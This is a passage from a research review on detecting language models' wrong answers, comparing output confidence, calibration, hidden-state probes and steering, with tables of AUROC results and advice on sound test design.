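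The researchers also steered the models by subtracting the sign direction at the selected layers. At the highest strength, this changed 81% of Llama's wrong minus signs in integration problems, but only 4% of Phi's. A random vector of the same size changed one sign in 923 cases across all the models. Phi's errors appeared in the late layers even more consistently than those of most other models, so its low rate wasn't due to a failure to find where it writes the sign. In Phi's determinant errors, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits, and about 15 layers contributed to that lead.

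Steering correct solutions showed what the direction represents. The next table gives the share of signs that changed in the determinant problems.

| Model | Wrong minus signs | Correct minus signs | Correct plus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

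In every model except Phi, steering changed a larger share of the correct minus signs than of the wrong ones. In Llama and Qwen it changed none of the correct plus signs, so in those models the direction controls whether the model writes a minus, regardless of whether a minus is correct. In Mistral it changed correct signs of both kinds. Steering every solution would fix some errors and introduce others, so using it as a correction would require knowing first which signs were wrong.

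## How well do the signals detect errors on new questions?

Output confidence detects many errors when a model is fairly accurate, and adding internal signals usually improves detection only slightly. Most of the earlier results compared right and wrong answers on average, but a detector has to judge single answers, often to kinds of questions that weren't used to build it.

### Why a clear difference can make a weak detector

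Suppose a model gets 800 questions right and 200 wrong, and a signal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the two averages differ by 0.3, the t value is about 3.8, so the difference is highly significant. But for two such curves a distance *d* apart, the AUROC is

$$\Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

which is only 0.58 for a distance of 0.3. To catch half of the errors, a researcher would have to flag every answer that scores below the average wrong one. That catches 100 errors but also flags 306 right answers. Only 25% of the flagged answers are then wrong, compared with 20% of all answers.

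| Difference in averages | AUROC | Right answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 306 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 170 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 53 | 65% |

A larger sample makes the difference in averages more certain but doesn't move the curves apart, so the detector stays as weak as before.

### Confidence from the output

The simplest detector is the probability that the model gives to its chosen letter, known as the maximum softmax probability (about 0.56 in the Australia example). *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested this probability and the maximum logit, which is the chosen letter's score before softmax. The tests covered 14 chat models, five multiple-choice question sets and two prompt wordings. The table gives averages for eight of the models.

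| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum probability | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | – |

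The maximum probability detected errors better than the maximum logit in 10 of the 12 models where Plaut and colleagues could compute both. Adding 5 to every logit would raise the maximum logit without changing any probability, so a high logit alone doesn't show that the chosen answer is much more probable than the others.

More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. The selection of close calls would produce this pattern. In the bell-curve example, right and wrong answers have equally large margins when the mean gold margin is 0, so the AUROC is 0.5. When the mean is 1, the AUROC is about 0.80. But SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost the same accuracy and very different AUROCs, so you can't tell how informative a model's confidence is from its accuracy alone.

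The AUROC also depends on the context in which researchers measure the probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) scored a fixed set of answers in three contexts. The average AUROC was 0.775 in the prompt that had produced the answers, 0.730 after the word "Guess:", and 0.573 in a bare context. An internal signal can therefore look impressive simply because it was compared with output confidence from an unfavourable prompt.

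### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 56% of answers with a confidence of 0.56 are correct. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and has a confidence of 0.7 on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Plaut and colleagues give the opposite case, a model with a confidence of 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one, which has an AUROC of 1 even though its confidence in wrong answers is far too high.

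Most of the 14 chat models were overconfident. The more accurate models were better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but they weren't reliably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which isn't significant).

Calibration matters when someone has to decide whether to accept an answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and declining to answer earns nothing. With a calibrated confidence *p*, answering has an expected value of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so the model should answer when

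$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

A model with a confidence of 0.56 should answer if an error loses 1 point but decline if an error loses 2. An overconfident model would answer too often under this rule. Plaut and colleagues instead chose a threshold using 20 questions with known answers, which improved the scores substantially for both penalties. A model whose confidence ranks its answers well but is poorly calibrated can therefore be useful if some labelled questions are available.

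### Hard questions and wrong answers

A confidence score that only identifies hard questions is useful for deciding which ones a person should check, but not for choosing between two answers to the same question.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested models that reason at length and averaged each of four measures of token certainty over the complete response. In all 60 combinations of model, question set and measure, certainty ranked responses to different questions better than it ranked answers to the same question. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34 combinations. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the two statistics measure different things.

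Early in the reasoning, Kirin's hidden-state probes could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, but across questions they added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. A single AUROC over all answers can hide this difference.

### What hidden states add to confidence

A probe that predicts errors may only be measuring the model's confidence from an earlier layer. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested this on Wikipedia text. Its probes use the hidden state in one layer to predict the loss on the next token, which is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability. An "error" here is a poor prediction of the next token, not a wrong answer to a question.

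Carmichael used partial correlation, which measures the relationship between two quantities after removing what a third explains. For a probe score *x*, a loss *y* and one control *z*, it is

$$\rho_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

If the probe and the loss have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the model's uncertainty, their partial correlation controlling for that uncertainty is 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22, which is less than half the original correlation.

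The experiment controlled for the maximum softmax probability and the length of the hidden-state vector. In the smallest GPT-2, these controls lowered the correlation from 0.549 to 0.282, and adding entropy as a third control lowered it to 0.196. Across 13 models, the two standard controls removed an average of 57.7% of the original correlation. The last column of the table also controls for a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer.

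| Model | After controlling for confidence | Also controlling for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |

The probes detected a clear additional signal in some models and almost none in others. Using more flexible probes or other layers didn't recover the signal where it was weak. The Pythia models share their training data and much of their training procedure, so they are the best test of architecture's effect. The two sizes with 24 layers and 16 heads had values near 0.10, while the other six ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. Pythia 1.4B had a value of about 0.30 early in training, but it fell later.

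Architecture can't be the whole explanation, despite the paper's title. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden-state size, but their values are 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael attributes the difference to their training.

Carmichael tested transfer by applying the Wikipedia probes, without retraining, to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini on SQuAD (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical multiple choice) and TruthfulQA. The probe and the confidence score each flagged 20% of the questions. In seven of the nine combinations of model and test, 10.9–13.4% of all errors were ones that only the probe had flagged.

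A random detector would also flag some errors that confidence misses, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Qwen got about 40% of the MedQA questions wrong. The confidence score flagged 20% of the questions, so it could catch between a fifth of the errors (if it did no better than chance) and half of them. A random detector that also flagged 20% of the questions would then catch another 10–16% of the errors. The probe caught 13.4%, which is within that range. On next-token prediction with GPT-2, Carmichael calculates that a random detector would catch 13.0%, while the probe caught 14.4%.

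On TruthfulQA, the probes also failed to identify wrong answers that the models gave with high confidence. Their AUROCs were 0.499 for Qwen, 0.568 for Mistral and 0.556 for Phi-3. An internal signal would be most valuable for these errors because output confidence can't reveal them.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested more directly whether hidden states help detect wrong multiple-choice answers when added to output signals. Adding them raised the AUROC over a baseline of output signals by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. Both gains were significant, but only Llama's met a stricter requirement that the lower end of the confidence interval exceed 0.02. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carmichael's weak results for the larger Llama models, which were for detecting poor next-token predictions rather than wrong multiple-choice answers.

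In another task from the same study, the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. Hidden states alone detected errors better there than on multiple-choice questions, but they improved the baseline by at most 0.004. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. A probe's high AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the AUROC from simpler information.

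### Combining several layers

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a language model's answer was right. They used six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. One version of the classifier used logit-lens features from every layer, such as entropy and the rank of the output token. Another used the hidden state at the first output token, and a third used how much the feed-forward networks changed the logit-lens probabilities. For comparison, the researchers asked the models to rate their own confidence.

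| Information used | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after seeing the answer | 0.512–0.783 | 0.501–0.629 |
| Logit-lens features | 0.747–0.847 | 0.711–0.939 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.616–0.774 | 0.576–0.740 |
| Feed-forward changes | 0.715–0.768 | 0.537–0.555 |

The ranges run from the worst model to the best. The measure of feed-forward changes worked fairly well on TriviaQA, which asks open trivia questions, but was close to chance on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. So a detector that works on free-form answers may fail when the model only has to output a letter.

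Liu and colleagues say the hidden states are nearly as good as the logit-lens features. That fits many of the accuracy figures better than it fits the AUROCs, where the hidden states trailed by 0.19 on MMLU for Llama 2 7B and by 0.21 for Qwen2.5 7B. A random forest may also be a poor way to read hidden states, because it splits on one dimension at a time.

The most important logit-lens features were the entropy and cross-entropy in the last layer, which measure output confidence. In a separate comparison, features from all the earlier layers together gave a higher AUROC than features from the last layer alone. But the earlier layers supplied many more features, so this doesn't show that any single earlier layer was more informative than the last.

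### Predicting an error before the answer

Some probes read the hidden state after the question but before the model has generated anything. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged these states over questions that a model answered correctly and over questions it answered wrongly. The difference between the two averages gives a "correctness direction", and the score of a new state *h* is its position along that direction:

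$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\|w\|}$$

μ is the midpoint between the averages. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *w* is (2, 0) and μ is (2, 1). A state of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it on the "right" side.

The researchers used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer and others to train and test the direction. They then applied the direction to new question sets. As a text-only baseline, they trained a classifier on each question's embedding from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs for the two methods, both trained on TriviaQA. The "Cities" set contains questions about which country a city is in.

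| Model | TriviaQA, text only | TriviaQA, direction | Cities, text only | Cities, direction | GSM8K, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.663 | 0.732 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.672 | 0.880 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.708 | 0.842 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.663 | 0.879 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.880 | 0.579 |
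| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.682 | 0.840 | 0.578 |

On Cities, the direction did better than the text-only classifier in every model, which is good evidence that it captures something about the model's knowledge beyond the type of question. On TriviaQA itself, the text-only classifier did better in five of the six models, so tests on familiar questions alone would have suggested that the hidden states were unnecessary.

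The direction failed on GSM8K's mathematics problems, and other methods sometimes beat it elsewhere. The text-only classifier did better for Qwen2.5 7B on questions about Olympic medals, and the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.913 on simple sums, compared with 0.835 for the direction.

Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and these replies had especially low scores. Part of the AUROC may therefore come from predicting when a model will decline to answer. They also didn't compare the direction with output probabilities. They compute the score before the model answers, so it is the same for every possible answer to a question and can't be used to pick the right one. They avoided multiple-choice questions to exclude lucky guesses.

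Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) used a more flexible probe in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*. The probe learns which prompt tokens to weight most heavily, then makes a prediction from the weighted average of their hidden states. These weights are separate from the model's own attention. In one version, the training target is the share of wrong answers in ten attempts (0.3 for three wrong answers) instead of a single "right" or "wrong" label.

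Across five models, this version reached AUROCs of 0.69–0.86 on SQuAD, 0.66–0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.59–0.75 on HotpotQA. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model and question set, so the figures don't show whether a probe works on a new kind of question. Results were weaker on MMLU-Pro, the only test with lettered options.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
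| Prompt length | 0.592 | 0.602 |
| Linear probe, before the answer | 0.639 | 0.692 |
| Attention probe, before the answer | 0.500 | 0.744 |
| Attention probe trained on error rates, before the answer | 0.536 | 0.570 |
| Output entropy, after the answer | 0.650 | 0.723 |

Entropy needs no training, but it beat every probe on the smaller model and came within about 0.02 of the best probe on the larger one. The attention probe's AUROC was exactly 0.500, which suggests that its training failed and that it gave every question the same score.

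### How to test a detector

A sound test uses separate questions for choosing heads and layers, training the detector, and final testing. Otherwise, a high score that arose by chance can be mistaken for a real signal. On 800 right and 200 wrong answers, the best of 1,024 independent, uninformative heads would reach an AUROC of about 0.57. All versions of a question should stay in the same set, so that a probe isn't tested on another version of a question it was trained on.

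The options should appear in several orders, because a model's preference for one letter also predicts errors. If a model chooses A on 40% of questions but A is correct on only 25%, at most 62.5% of its A answers can be right. A probe that detects the letter A can then predict errors without detecting the answer's content. Researchers should therefore include the chosen letter in the baseline and report the AUROC separately for each position of the correct answer.

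Length needs a similar control. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether a model's program would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The study also removed the linear effect of prompt length from each dimension of the hidden state and trained a probe on the remainder. Nonlinear effects may remain, so comparing right and wrong answers of similar length is a useful further check.

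A text-only classifier should see the same question, options and chosen answer as the detector. The next comparison is with output confidence. One way to make it is to fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=b_0+b_1\cdot\text{margin}+b_2\cdot\text{entropy}+b_3\cdot\text{signal}$$

with and without the last term, and compare the two AUROCs on the test questions. With 800 right and 200 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.04. Small gains therefore need a large test, or at least a paired comparison on the same answers.

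Researchers should also report the signal separately for the chosen answer, the correct answer and the other wrong options. The attention shares below are invented examples for four-option questions that the model answered incorrectly.

| Chosen answer | Gold answer | Each other distractor | What the signal tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | The choice |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | The choice and the correct answer equally |
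| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |

The first pattern can't help detect errors if the chosen answer's share is also 0.40 when the model is right. If the share is 0.55 when the model is right, its size can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Finally, researchers should test the detector on a different question set without retraining it or changing its threshold. If every score drops by the same amount on the new set, the AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold flags many more answers.

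### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons at length, researchers must choose whether to measure its confidence before, during or after the reasoning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) uses the probability of the answer letter after the reasoning. But by then the model may already have stated its answer, which makes the letter nearly certain even if the answer is wrong, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemini.

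When a signal is read before the reasoning starts, the model may not have worked out anything yet. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites the weak results of question-only probes on mathematics as a reason to probe hidden states during the reasoning.

Probes on a model's hidden states during reasoning can detect errors well, but classifiers that use the text can do nearly as well. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe that followed the hidden states from step to step reached an AUROC of 0.81 in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a text baseline. The probe's advantage was statistically significant but smaller than the margin the study had set. The length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem also predict errors, so a probe on long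 reasoning needs stronger controls than a probe on a single-letter answer.

### Models with closed internals

Probes and attention measurements require access to a model's internal activations. Miftakhova and Zaytsev point out that this rules out models available only through a commercial interface. The largest model in the probe studies above has 70 billion parameters, so those studies don't show how well such detectors would work on the most capable closed models.

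Even output probabilities may be incomplete. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT's interface returned probabilities for at most five tokens, and Gemini's returned none. *MORABLES* reported 20 tokens for GPT-4o, so researchers have to check the limits for their model and interface. A candidate missing from the list can't have a higher probability than the lowest one shown. If the chosen letter has a probability of 0.90 and the last token listed has 0.01, the chosen letter leads any missing candidate by at least ln 90, or about 4.5 logits.

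A researcher who has no token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence, but this is often a poor substitute. On TriviaQA, Cencerrado and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.50–0.64 for stated confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, where the models rated answers supplied to them, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.775 for token probabilities in the original prompt.
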